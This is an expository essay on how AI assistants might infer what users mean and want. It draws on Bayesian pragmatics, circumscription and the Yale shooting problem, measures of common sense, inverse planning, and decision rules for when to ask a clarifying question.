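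The priors did matter. For every ten points higher a participant's first estimate was, the second was about five points higher, compared with less than one point in Degen's study. But the anti-exhaustive effect didn't appear. Only 15 of the 147 participants who heard "The sandwich" raised their estimate of the chance of soup. The model predicts such increases when the first estimate is high, but they were more common when it was low, so they were probably mistakes.

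A separate group typed what they thought Alex would say. None of the 72 people who were told that she had bought both items mentioned only the sandwich. A listener who knew this should have concluded that "The sandwich" meant no soup, whatever the price of the deal. The listeners still relied on their priors, so they weren't applying Bayes' rule to how people in the experiment actually spoke.

The basic RSA model fitted the combined data worst of the nine models tested. Degen's model tied for the best fit, but only by assuming a probability of 0.86 that the ordinary prior didn't apply, which is implausible for a lunch order. It also fell well behind when the researchers treated "the sandwich and the soup" and "just the sandwich" as equally effortful to say. The models that then did best included a rule of meaning that lets "the sandwich" stand for "only the sandwich" without calculating probabilities.

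These results count against using the basic model to interpret "Delete some of the files", but they don't show that speakers ignore what listeners expect. People were slightly more likely to spell out that Alex had bought only the sandwich when they thought soup was likely, as RSA predicts. A user who expects an assistant to empty the folder may likewise take more care to say "only some".

How much weight a listener gives to the exact words, relative to prior expectations, also depends on who is speaking. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment by Edward Gibson and colleagues with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Listeners were more willing to supply the missing "to" when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. The accent made no difference when repairing the sentence would have taken two changes. In Bayesian terms, a less fluent speaker's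 exact words are weaker evidence, so the prior counts for more. An assistant that treats every user as equally careful would read too much into some people's choice of words. Whether language models adjust for the speaker in this way needs separate testing.

### Pragmatic models that follow instructions

In the experiments on lunch orders and wet grass, people judged what a sentence meant. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) applies similar reasoning to systems that have to act. One set of instructions gave directions through virtual hallways. A system told to "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects" passed two objects and continued to a sofa. The instruction allowed this, but someone who wanted the system to reach the sofa would more naturally have said "go to the sofa".

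Their solution used two small neural networks trained on human instructions. A listener network proposed up to 40 routes. For each route, a speaker network calculated how likely a person would be to describe it in the words of the instruction. The system chose the route with the highest weighted product of the two networks' probabilities.

This improved accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points in the hallways. In the hardest version, with instructions several sentences long, accuracy rose from 13.5 to 24.5 per cent, though an earlier system with more hand-built knowledge had reached 35.4. The gains in three other environments were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points. Replacing the speaker networks with extra listener networks didn't help as much, so the improvement didn't come only from using more networks.

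The networks are primitive by current standards, but the design shows how a pragmatic system can avoid a handwritten prior. The listener network learned from examples which routes were likely. It also proposed the candidate routes, so if it missed the correct one, reasoning about the speaker couldn't recover it.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when this kind of reasoning helps. Their participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction (take the spotted red mushroom) or a description (spots are worth one point). Some tourists would go on to other patches without the guide. After excluding people who failed the checks, the researchers had 2,772 messages from 99 participants.

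A literal listener learns nothing about other mushrooms from an instruction, and picks at random if the named one is missing. The pragmatic listener infers which features would have made the instruction helpful, and can use that inference in the next patch. Pragmatic inference raised the average reward across all possible patches by 0.42 points for the 1,203 instructions, but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions.

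The loss came from the model's mistaken assumption that guides would say whatever earned tourists the most points, even if that meant exaggerating, for example by saying that spots worth one point were worth two. The human guides nearly always told the truth. The pragmatic listener therefore treated accurate descriptions as possible exaggerations, while the literal listener believed them.

The researchers also tried telling the listener how many patches each tourist would visit. A listener that inferred this number from the message earned slightly more on average than one that was told it (0.94 points versus 0.93), even though its inference could be wrong. People hadn't adjusted their messages exactly as the theory predicted. An assistant can do worse with an elaborate model of the user than with no model if the user doesn't behave as the model predicts.

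### Letting a language model supply the alternatives

The example of the files had two readings and two or three possible phrases, but real users can say almost anything. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) lists three ways to find the alternatives that a pragmatic model needs. Researchers can write them by hand, collect them from people in a separate experiment, or generate them with a language model. Handwritten lists don't carry over to new situations and experiments are expensive, so the paper proposes the third method.

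Their framework, SAGE, has three kinds of parts. Proposers are language models that generate phrases or interpretations. Evaluators, which can also be language models, judge, for example, whether a phrase is true or how typical a situation is. Selectors are ordinary program code that combines the results according to a theory of communication.

In one test, the system had to describe a target so that a listener could tell it apart from other items. The proposer suggested descriptions, and the evaluator checked whether each was true of the target and of the other items. The selector calculated the proportion of other items that each description ruled out. If no description ruled out all the other items, the proposer added detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds.

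In two further tests, the systems interpreted oddly worded phrases and Gricean implicatures, often more accurately than simpler methods did. The proposers reliably produced suitable alternatives, but the evaluators were better at intuitive judgements than at measures defined by a theory. This is a problem for a formal account because its calculations depend on those measures.

With SAGE, a designer no longer has to decide for each request which phrases the user might have used, and so has less opportunity to choose a list that gives the desired answer. The alternatives now depend on the language model, its training, the prompt and the number of suggestions requested. In the files example with equal priors, the probability of "not all" is 0.75 if the proposer suggests only "all" as an alternative to "some". Adding "some but not all" can reduce this to 0.50 if the evaluator applies no extra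 penalty to the phrase. Someone who sees only the final answer won't know which list produced it.

The choice is easier to examine than the parameters of a language model, because the proposer writes its suggestions as text. A designer can compare lists from different models and prompts to see whether the preferred reading changes, and can also check the lists against what people say. In the lunch experiment, participants who knew that Alex had bought only the sandwich typed explicit phrases such as "just the sandwich" about as often as "the sandwich", so a list that left out the explicit phrases would have been wrong.

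## Common sense as default assumptions

The pragmatic models still needed a prior that rules out stealing the coffee. Common sense is the obvious source of that prior, but the term can mean either knowledge of how things normally are, including what people normally want, or whatever most people accept.

*Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes two definitions of common sense from AI research, both about knowledge of the world. For McCarthy, a program has common sense if it can work out a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it already knows and anything it is told. Douglas Lenat and colleagues describe common sense as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. The historian Sophia Rosenfeld, quoted in *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing*,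 notes that people also use the term for truisms that all sensible people accept without argument.

These meanings can lead an assistant to different answers. Suppose everyone in a household believes bread stays fresh longest in the fridge, when it actually goes stale faster there than in a cupboard. If one of them asks the assistant to put the bread where it will keep best, the assistant would choose the cupboard if it went by how bread behaves, but the fridge if it went by what the household believes.

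### Assuming that things are normal

Rules about how things normally are have endless exceptions. In 1982 Marvin Minsky used birds to argue that logic was unsuited to common sense. The rule that birds can fly fails for ostriches and dead birds, and a critic can always add more exceptions. McCarthy responded in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), using a method he had introduced in *Circumscription* two years earlier.

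With *circumscription*, a programmer writes that a bird can fly unless it is abnormal, and lists some kinds of abnormal bird, such as ostriches. The program then assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the stated facts require it. If the programmer states that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety can fly. If the programmer later adds that Tweety is an ostrich, the program withdraws that conclusion. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, assigns abnormality to particular aspects of a thing, so an ostrich can be abnormal with respect to flying but normal with respect to laying eggs.

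Logicians call a state of affairs that satisfies all the stated facts a *model*, which has nothing to do with a language model. Writing Ab(M) for the set of abnormalities in a model M, the definition is:

M is minimal if there is no model M′ such that Ab(M′) ⊊ Ab(M)

A model M is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of M's. *AI Applications of Circumscription* (1983) lets all other facts differ between the models being compared. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every minimal model.

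Assuming as few exceptions as possible is a simplicity principle. Suppose a description of the world uses no bits for whatever is normal and ten bits for each exception. The shortest description is then the one with the fewest exceptions, and if each bit halves the probability, each extra exception makes a description about a thousand times less probable. Circumscription is more cautious, because it compares sets of exceptions instead of counting them. A model with one exception doesn't eliminate a model with five different ones, although the first would be about a trillion times more probable by the bit count.

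To apply the method to "Get me a coffee", a designer might write that the person normally wants a drink, within minutes, at no cost, and without anyone losing their property. Five possible responses then have these abnormalities:

| Response | Abnormal in |
|---|---|
| A cup from the pot | Nothing |
| A cup from a shop | Cost |
| A cup snatched from a stranger | Property |
| A cup ordered for delivery in three weeks | Cost, time |
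| A coffee plantation | Cost, time, product |

The method ranks the cup from the pot well above the alternatives. It also handles unspoken limits better than description length did, because a limit such as "without hurting anyone" adds no penalty here and breaking it counts as an exception.

Now suppose the pot is empty. A cup from a shop is abnormal only in its cost. The late delivery and the plantation are abnormal in cost and in other ways too, so the shop cup eliminates them. It doesn't eliminate the snatched cup, which is abnormal in a different way. Both cups are minimal, so the assistant can conclude only that it should buy a coffee or steal one.

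McCarthy's 1984 draft includes *prioritized circumscription*, which breaks such ties by minimising some abnormalities before others. A designer who puts property ahead of cost gets the right answer. This is better than judging each request separately, since one ranking covers many requests, but the designer has to supply the ranking, which is itself a piece of common sense.

### The Yale shooting problem

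*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) presents a more surprising tie, now known as the Yale shooting problem. It concerns the assumption that facts stay true until something changes them.

If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is still awake. Ordinary logic can't derive this unless somebody has written a rule that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, there are 5,000 such combinations to consider. McCarthy proposed replacing them with a single default. Hanks and McDermott tested it on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person. Their four rules are, in effect:

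1. At the start, the person is alive.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting a loaded gun leaves the person dead, and is abnormal with respect to staying alive.
4. Every fact stays true through every event, unless that combination is abnormal at that moment.

Working forwards gives the expected story. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading, so the person stays alive and the gun is now loaded. Nothing forces one during the wait either, so the gun stays loaded. When the gun is fired, rule 3 applies and the person dies, which is the only abnormality in the story.

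We get a different result if we work backwards, assuming that the shot is not abnormal and the person therefore survives. By rule 3, the gun can't have been loaded when the shot was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Rule 4 permits this, again with one abnormality.

| Model | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
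| Intended | Loaded, alive | Loaded, alive | Loaded, dead | The shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended | Loaded, alive | Unloaded, alive | Unloaded, alive | The wait unloads the gun |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended story because no rule mentions using up bullets.)

Both models are minimal. Every story has at least one abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded through the wait, the shot is abnormal. Each model has only one abnormality, and the two are different, so neither model's set contains the other's. Circumscription does exclude less plausible stories. If the person dies of fright during the loading, the gun is still loaded at the shot, so that story has the intended model's abnormality and an extra one.

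The rules therefore imply only that either the person dies or the gun unloads itself during the wait. Counting exceptions wouldn't settle which, because each outcome involves exactly one. An assistant that planned this way couldn't be sure that a hob it had switched on would still be hot when someone touched it a minute later, because the hob cooling by itself would count as one exception, and so would the hand being burnt.

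Hanks and McDermott accept that default assumptions sometimes tie. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Hanks and McDermott find it hard to imagine what a logic could conclude about Nixon other than a tie. In the shooting story, people have no doubt about the answer, but the logic can't reach it. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other systems of default reasoning, including one that McDermott had helped to invent.

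There is no general procedure for counting the minimal models of a set of rules. This makes circumscription awkward for an assistant, which has to answer quickly.

### Choosing what to minimise

One repair compares the stories in order of time and prefers the one whose abnormalities come later. The two stories first differ during the wait, when only the unintended one has an abnormality, so the rule selects the intended one. A program can apply a rule of this kind. In *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*, Tın and Akman implemented the shooting problem using Yoav Shoham's causal theories, which combine statements about causes with a similar preference.

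Preferring to place exceptions as late as possible works well for predicting events but badly for explaining past ones. Suppose an assistant leaves milk in the office fridge on Friday and finds it gone on Monday. This preference implies that the milk disappeared moments before the assistant opened the door, but most people would say it could have gone at any time.

Another repair minimises causes. The designer states general laws, such as that loading makes a gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun kills. The program assumes that there are as few other laws as possible, and that facts change only when a law changes them. The unintended story now needs an additional law that waiting unloads guns. This doesn't make any other law unnecessary, because the law about shooting holds whether or not this particular gun is loaded.

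*Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) takes a related approach, assuming that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it arose. Firing a loaded gun at a living person is then abnormal even in a story where nobody does it, so unloading the gun no longer avoids an exception.

The missing milk is also a problem for causal laws. If the only event since Friday is waiting, the simplest new law is that waiting makes milk disappear, which would apply to all milk from then on. To avoid this, the designer has to allow for unreported events, such as a colleague making tea, and decide how heavily to penalise assuming them.

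All these methods prefer the model that minimises something, but they differ in what they minimise. Designers choose between them by checking which gives the answer they already consider sensible. The result also depends on which facts are assumed to stay the same by default, just as description length depends on the choice of reference language. A gun could be called "lunloaded" when it is loaded before the wait or unloaded after it. If the default applies to whether the gun is lunloaded instead of whether it is loaded, the only minimal model is the one in which the gun unloads itself.

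### Measuring what people accept

Defining common sense as what people accept seems to remove the designer's opinion, since researchers can ask people what they accept. The usual definition, "what all sensible people know", doesn't work for this purpose. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that this definition is circular if having common sense is what makes people sensible.

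Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, who work at the lab, published a measure in 2024 that doesn't require anyone to decide who is sensible. They gathered 4,407 claims from seven sources:

| Source | Claims |
|---|---|
| Participants writing about a given subject | 832 |
| Aphorisms | 709 |
| ATOMIC, a collection built for AI research | 697 |
| Political campaign emails | 668 |
| Participants completing a sentence | 630 |
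| ConceptNet, another AI collection | 581 |
| News media | 290 |

Researchers recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims, and each claim received about 23 ratings. Participants said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

Whiting and Watts combined the answers into a score that they call *commonsensicality*. If p is the proportion of people who agree with a claim, and a is the proportion who correctly predict the majority's view, then

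consensus: c = 2 × |p − ½|

commonsensicality: m = √(c × a)

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. That gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a score of 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Its consensus is 0.14, so its score couldn't exceed 0.38 even if everyone predicted the majority view correctly. A claim that everyone rejects can score as high as one that everyone accepts, which is useful for limits such as not stealing.

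Awareness matters for requests because speakers who overestimate how many people share their view will leave out things the listener needs to hear. CSSLab reports that people systematically overestimate agreement with statements about religion, but their estimates for technical topics are almost perfect on average.

Plainly worded factual claims about everyday physical reality scored highest. Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to how closely people matched the majority, but skill at understanding other people's thoughts did. Groups may still hold different beliefs, because two groups can disagree with the majority equally often but on different claims.

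The researchers also measured *pq common sense*, the largest proportion p of people who share beliefs about a proportion q of the claims. People shared a belief about a claim if they had the same view of it and made the same prediction of the majority's view. The ratings covered only about one per cent of all pairs of people and claims, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict the rest, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains.

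Whiting and Watts call collective common sense "rare" in their study's abstract, reprinted in Lewis (2024), *Who Knows*. Liu (2024) reports second-hand, in reading-group slides titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, that about 8 per cent of people shared a quarter of a sample of 50 claims and almost nobody shared half. According to Liu, Whiting and Watts thought the true overlap was probably even smaller, because their statistical model tended to overestimate agreement.

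However, this is a very demanding test. If 90 per cent of people accept each claim, and their answers to different claims are independent, only 25 per cent will accept all the claims in a set of 13, and 7 per cent in a set of 25. The sample of 50 was also chosen to include claims with low scores. An assistant usually needs people to agree about one request at a time, so the scores for single claims are more relevant than the size of the shared set.

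### Language models and the majority

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) put the same questions to 35 language models. They scored each model on how often its own answer matched the human majority's and how often it predicted that majority correctly. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the human participants, but 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. Scores did not correlate significantly with the models' popularity on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers.

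The set includes GPT-5, but most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. A model also scores lower when it disagrees with people, though an assistant may sometimes have good reason to disagree. Claude 3 Opus rejected the aphorism about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. For interpreting a request, being able to predict people's judgments is more useful than sharing them.

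A second test treated each model as a simulated population. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.9, the researchers counted 90 per cent of its simulated people as agreeing. They then calculated a commonsensicality score for every claim and correlated the models' scores with the human scores. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, and GPT-4o's was 0.13. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Some of the difference between the halves is probably chance, since each half supplied only about a dozen ratings per claim.

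Many models gave answers with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably comes from the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant. Such extreme probabilities are a poor guide to how much people disagree. A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 0.99, when 57 per cent of people agree, gives no sign that it would be worth asking the user.

### One prior for people who disagree

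A single common-sense prior can allow for disagreement. If 60 per cent of people who ask for coffee want milk in it, a prior of 0.6 is correct for a stranger, even though it describes no individual's taste. A prior should express uncertainty, including uncertainty that comes from differences between people. It no longer does so if a designer replaces the 60 per cent with a rule that coffee normally has milk. Benchmarks for common sense often do something similar by marking one answer as correct. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of those labels.

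Choosing which people to count is harder. The participants in both studies were English speakers living in the United States. Someone who asks for "a coffee" in Rome probably expects an espresso, and someone in Chicago probably doesn't. If 95 per cent of Romans and 5 per cent of Chicagoans want one, a prior that averages the two cities puts the probability of an espresso at 50 per cent, which is badly wrong in both. An assistant that knows where the user is can use a separate prior for each city. But someone still has to decide which differences deserve separate priors, much as a court has to decide whose habits to attribute to a reasonable person.

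One reply to these worries is that people may agree far more about everyday requests than about general claims. Almost a third of the claims were aphorisms or came from campaign emails, which are poor sources of statements that everyone accepts. Nguyen and colleagues found that facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Scores were also higher for claims about the physical world than about society, for literal language than for figures of speech, and for everyday experiences than for abstract rules.

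*The Paradox of Social Interaction* gives another reason to expect agreement, arguing that two people can work out an intention from their common ground, meaning what both of them know. Someone who opens a book, writes in it and hands it over is giving a signed copy, because the writing would be pointless if they only wanted to show it for a moment. The two people need only enough common ground to understand this action, even if they disagree about what it takes to run a country.

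The reply is plausible for the worst errors, since hardly anyone thinks a request for coffee permits theft. But many requests also depend on opinions about social matters, such as how much of someone's money to spend or whether to interrupt a meeting, and people agreed less about claims of this kind. The rated claims were general statements, so the studies don't settle how much people agree about requests.

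Researchers could find out by applying the same formula to requests. If 98 of 100 people said the coffee request doesn't permit taking a stranger's cup, consensus would be 0.96. If 60 said it permits paying ten dollars for delivery, consensus would be 0.20. An assistant could reasonably assume the first limit without mentioning it, but ask before spending the money.

A high score for a general claim would not be enough to interpret an instruction. Nearly everyone may accept that coffee keeps people awake, but an assistant also needs a prior over people's goals to judge whether the person asking wants to stay awake.

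## Inferring the goal behind a request

Someone who asks for coffee at night with a half-written report on the screen probably wants to stay awake, while someone who has just brushed their teeth probably doesn't. *Inverse planning* turns this kind of reasoning, from what people do to what they want, into a calculation. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning assumes that a person was trying to reach a goal, and works out which goal would explain what they did and said.

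### From actions to goals

The calculation is Bayes' rule again, with goals in place of readings:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the goal prior, and the likelihood depends on how well people plan. Modellers often assume that people usually take the cheapest route to a goal, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × Q)

Q is the total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with this action. The higher β is, the more reliably the person chooses the action with the lowest Q.

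Suppose someone in a kitchen is four steps from the coffee pot on their left and four steps from the tap on their right. A person who wants coffee needs four steps if they start left and six if they start right, because they have to come back. With a β of 1, they step left first with probability 0.88, while a person who wants water does so with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step left raises the probability of coffee to 0.88 and a second raises it to 0.98. If only one person in ten wants coffee, the same two steps raise it to 0.45 and then 0.86.

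A few observed actions can therefore outweigh a poor prior about a person's goal. A chatbot that receives only a typed message has no actions to observe, but an agent working in a user's folders may be able to see which files the user has just opened or edited.

### A prior taken from household chores

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) is a test in which a robot watches a simulated person and then receives a request. In one example, the person takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop and says, "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" The options include a dry rag, a knife and a cooked burger. The robot should bring the knife, because the person is about to slice the fruit.

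The goal prior comes from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of hand-annotated household tasks. The researchers extracted 69 templates from it, which generate more than 300,000 goals. One template, for example, is slicing every fruit of some kind and putting it in a container. They describe the result as a common-sense prior, under which people cut fruit with knives, not hammers, and store it in jars, not bins. They did not have to set a probability for each request. But the prior covers only the chores in the collection, so a robot in an office would need a different one.

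The simulated person favours requests that save the most work and have short descriptions. Each possible request scores three times the number of actions it saves, minus 1.5 for each descriptive term. In one scene, the person needs a knife from the sink to slice an apple. Asking for the knife in the sink saves three actions and uses two terms, so it scores 6. Asking for anything in the sink saves one action on average and uses one term, so it scores 1.5. Probability grows exponentially with the score, so the first request is about 90 times as likely as the second. An RSA speaker then decides how much of the description to say aloud, and may shorten it to "Bring me that".

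The table gives success rates when players could see only the objects at their current location.

| What the request requires | People | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the object described | 76% | 25.5% |
| Also inferring the person's goal | 52% | 10.4% |
| Also reasoning about the choice of words | 20% | 3.9% |
| More information than the robot has | 8% | 5.3% |

The network was small and learned from expert demonstrations, so its scores don't show what a current language model would do. The human scores, from 25 episodes per level, are more informative. In theory, requests at the third level have a best answer, yet people found it only 36 per cent of the time even when they could see every object.

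Wan and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to their simulated speaker, who says too little because it chooses words as if the listener already knew the goal. A more realistic speaker would allow for the listener's uncertainty, but the researchers couldn't compute this over so many goals. Even with a reasonable prior over goals, a listener can still misinterpret an unrealistic speaker.

### Combining actions with words

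In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe a system called CLIPS, which treats a person's movements and words as evidence about the same goal. One test was a grid puzzle in which the person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors that need keys of the same colour. CLIPS watches the person move, hears one instruction and decides how to help:

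1. It gives each gem the same prior probability.
2. For each gem, it computes a plan for the person and the assistant together.
3. It calculates how likely the person's observed steps would be under each plan, using a formula like the one in the kitchen example.
4. It picks out a few important actions from each plan and writes them as a formal command. A language model then estimates how likely someone giving that command would be to use the words the person used.
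5. It combines these probabilities and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

When a person asks for "the red key" and there are three, CLIPS can pick the one that fits their route. If they ask for one red key but need two, it fetches both. It can also help when the person's goal is still uncertain. In one puzzle with two red doors, it opens the door that leads to two gems the person might want, rather than the door that leads to only one.

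CLIPS has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet moved might conclude that the person's goal needs no help.

The researchers compared CLIPS with 100 people, each of whom judged 15 of the puzzles:

| Who or what inferred the goal | Average probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 |
| People | 0.67 |
| CLIPS using only the words | 0.55 |
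| CLIPS using only the actions | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 |

No method could score 1, because the evidence sometimes fits several gems equally well. CLIPS's goal probabilities also correlated closely with people's average judgements (r = .93).

The GPT-4V result is also dated. GPT-4V was an early model that could read images, and the researchers showed it only the final frame of each puzzle. CLIPS used older base models, which the researchers chose because their probabilities were more spread out.

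Equal priors gave bad answers in the earlier kitchen example, but they work here because the researchers listed four gems and had no reason to think any one was more likely to be the goal. But CLIPS computes a separate plan for every goal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say becomes impractical when there are too many goals.

### Why behaviour does not determine the goal

Both systems assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without this assumption, even if the observer knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. They call this complete description of behaviour the *policy*, π, and divide it into two parts. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to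 how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions, complete with biases and mistakes. A pair fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

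Suppose someone drinks coffee at eleven at night and is still pacing the bedroom at three. Most people would say that they wanted both coffee and sleep, and misjudged the effect. Three other explanations fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the most rewarding action | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They wanted to drink the coffee and pace the room |
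| Always takes the least rewarding action | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They wanted to avoid both and failed perfectly |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | They wanted nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations *degenerate*. Watching the person for longer can't rule them out, because each one fits everything the person would ever do.

A preference for simple explanations looks like the natural remedy, but it fails when simplicity means Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

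1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A description of any fitting pair is therefore also a description of the policy, apart from a short instruction to run it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a short instruction. For the first, the instruction is to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, then choose the action with the highest number.
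3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include how large the effect is and for whom. If these details added 5,000 bits, the simplicity prior would make the realistic pair 2^5,000 times less probable than a degenerate one.

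That part of the argument is a conjecture. Someone could reply that people do have wants and a way of pursuing them, so the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain the realistic pair. Even then, a short instruction could run that program and build a degenerate pair from the resulting policy, so the realistic pair would at best tie with it on simplicity.

The realistic pair also has an opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then

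(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, so a person with the opposite wants and an opposite planner behaves identically. Adding the signs takes very few bits. In the kitchen example, changing β from 1 to −1 reverses the planner, so the person tends to walk away from what they want. With equal priors, the same step towards the coffee pot now implies a probability of 0.88 that the person wants water.

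Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but it would still allow a planner and reward function that use one degenerate explanation in some situations and a different one in the rest.

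The result depends on the reference language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the realistic pair can be written as the single character 0. Their theorem applies to "reasonable" languages, which have short commands for operations such as reversing a sign or choosing the largest number. A designer could avoid the theorem by choosing a language that favours the realistic pair, but would need to know a lot about what humans want.

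"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that anyone who infers wants from behaviour needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. HandMeThat and CLIPS both assume that people try to reach their goals instead of avoiding them, which is one such assumption.

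### Whether people can say what they want

Asking people what they want can't supply these assumptions by itself, because a policy covers everything a person does, including what they say. Someone who wanted to avoid coffee, but whose planner selected actions that went against their wants, would still say "I'd like a coffee". To learn anything from the sentence, a listener has to assume that people usually ask for what they want.

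This assumption is modest, and almost everyone makes it. A listener who accepts it can learn much more from what people say than from watching how they move. On hearing "I need to sleep tonight", a listener can rule out caffeinated coffee at once, while an observer might need weeks to discover that someone regrets drinking it.

Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on what people say about themselves. They cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes how people describe their own values. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These are good reasons to doubt that an interview could produce a complete reward function, but they matter much less for a simple question such as whether someone takes milk. Requests such as "help me spend less time on my phone" fall in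 between, because what the person says now may conflict with what they ask for an hour later.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help to identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that loses only if he has four tens. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Reading her decision procedure would show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that its labels meant what they seemed to mean. Applying this to a person would require knowing which parts of the brain represent what.

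### When to ask before acting

An assistant doesn't always need to settle a disagreement about the prior, because it can ask the user. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong for the user, L the cost of that mistake and q the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > q, or equivalently p > q / L

Suppose a question costs 2, a wrong deletion costs 100 and the wrong coffee costs 5. Two designers give the harmful reading prior probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, and the wording doesn't favour either reading. The expected cost of acting without asking is in brackets:

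| Request | Ask if p is above | Designer with 0.05 | Designer with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 0.02 | Ask (5) | Ask (50) |
| Fetch a coffee | 0.4 | Act (0.25) | Ask (2.5) |

The designers disagree by a factor of ten about the files, but both assistants should ask. The same disagreement about the coffee leads them to act differently, so more work on the prior would change what the assistant does only in the coffee case.

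The rule doesn't protect against a prior that assigns very high probability to the wrong reading. In the earlier coffee example, the two assistants favour different readings at odds of about a billion to one, so neither would ask unless the loss from a mistake exceeded about two billion.

Many questions only partly settle the matter, and some don't help at all. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule from decision theory:

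value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The assistant considers whether the answer to a question would be useful enough to justify asking it. Asking what to call the folder has no value if the assistant would delete the same files whatever the answer.

In their method, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, then predicts how the user would answer a question and how each answer would change those estimates. The researchers tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The model still supplies the initial probabilities, and somebody has to decide how much each outcome matters. The researchers made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as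 correctly guessing an animal.

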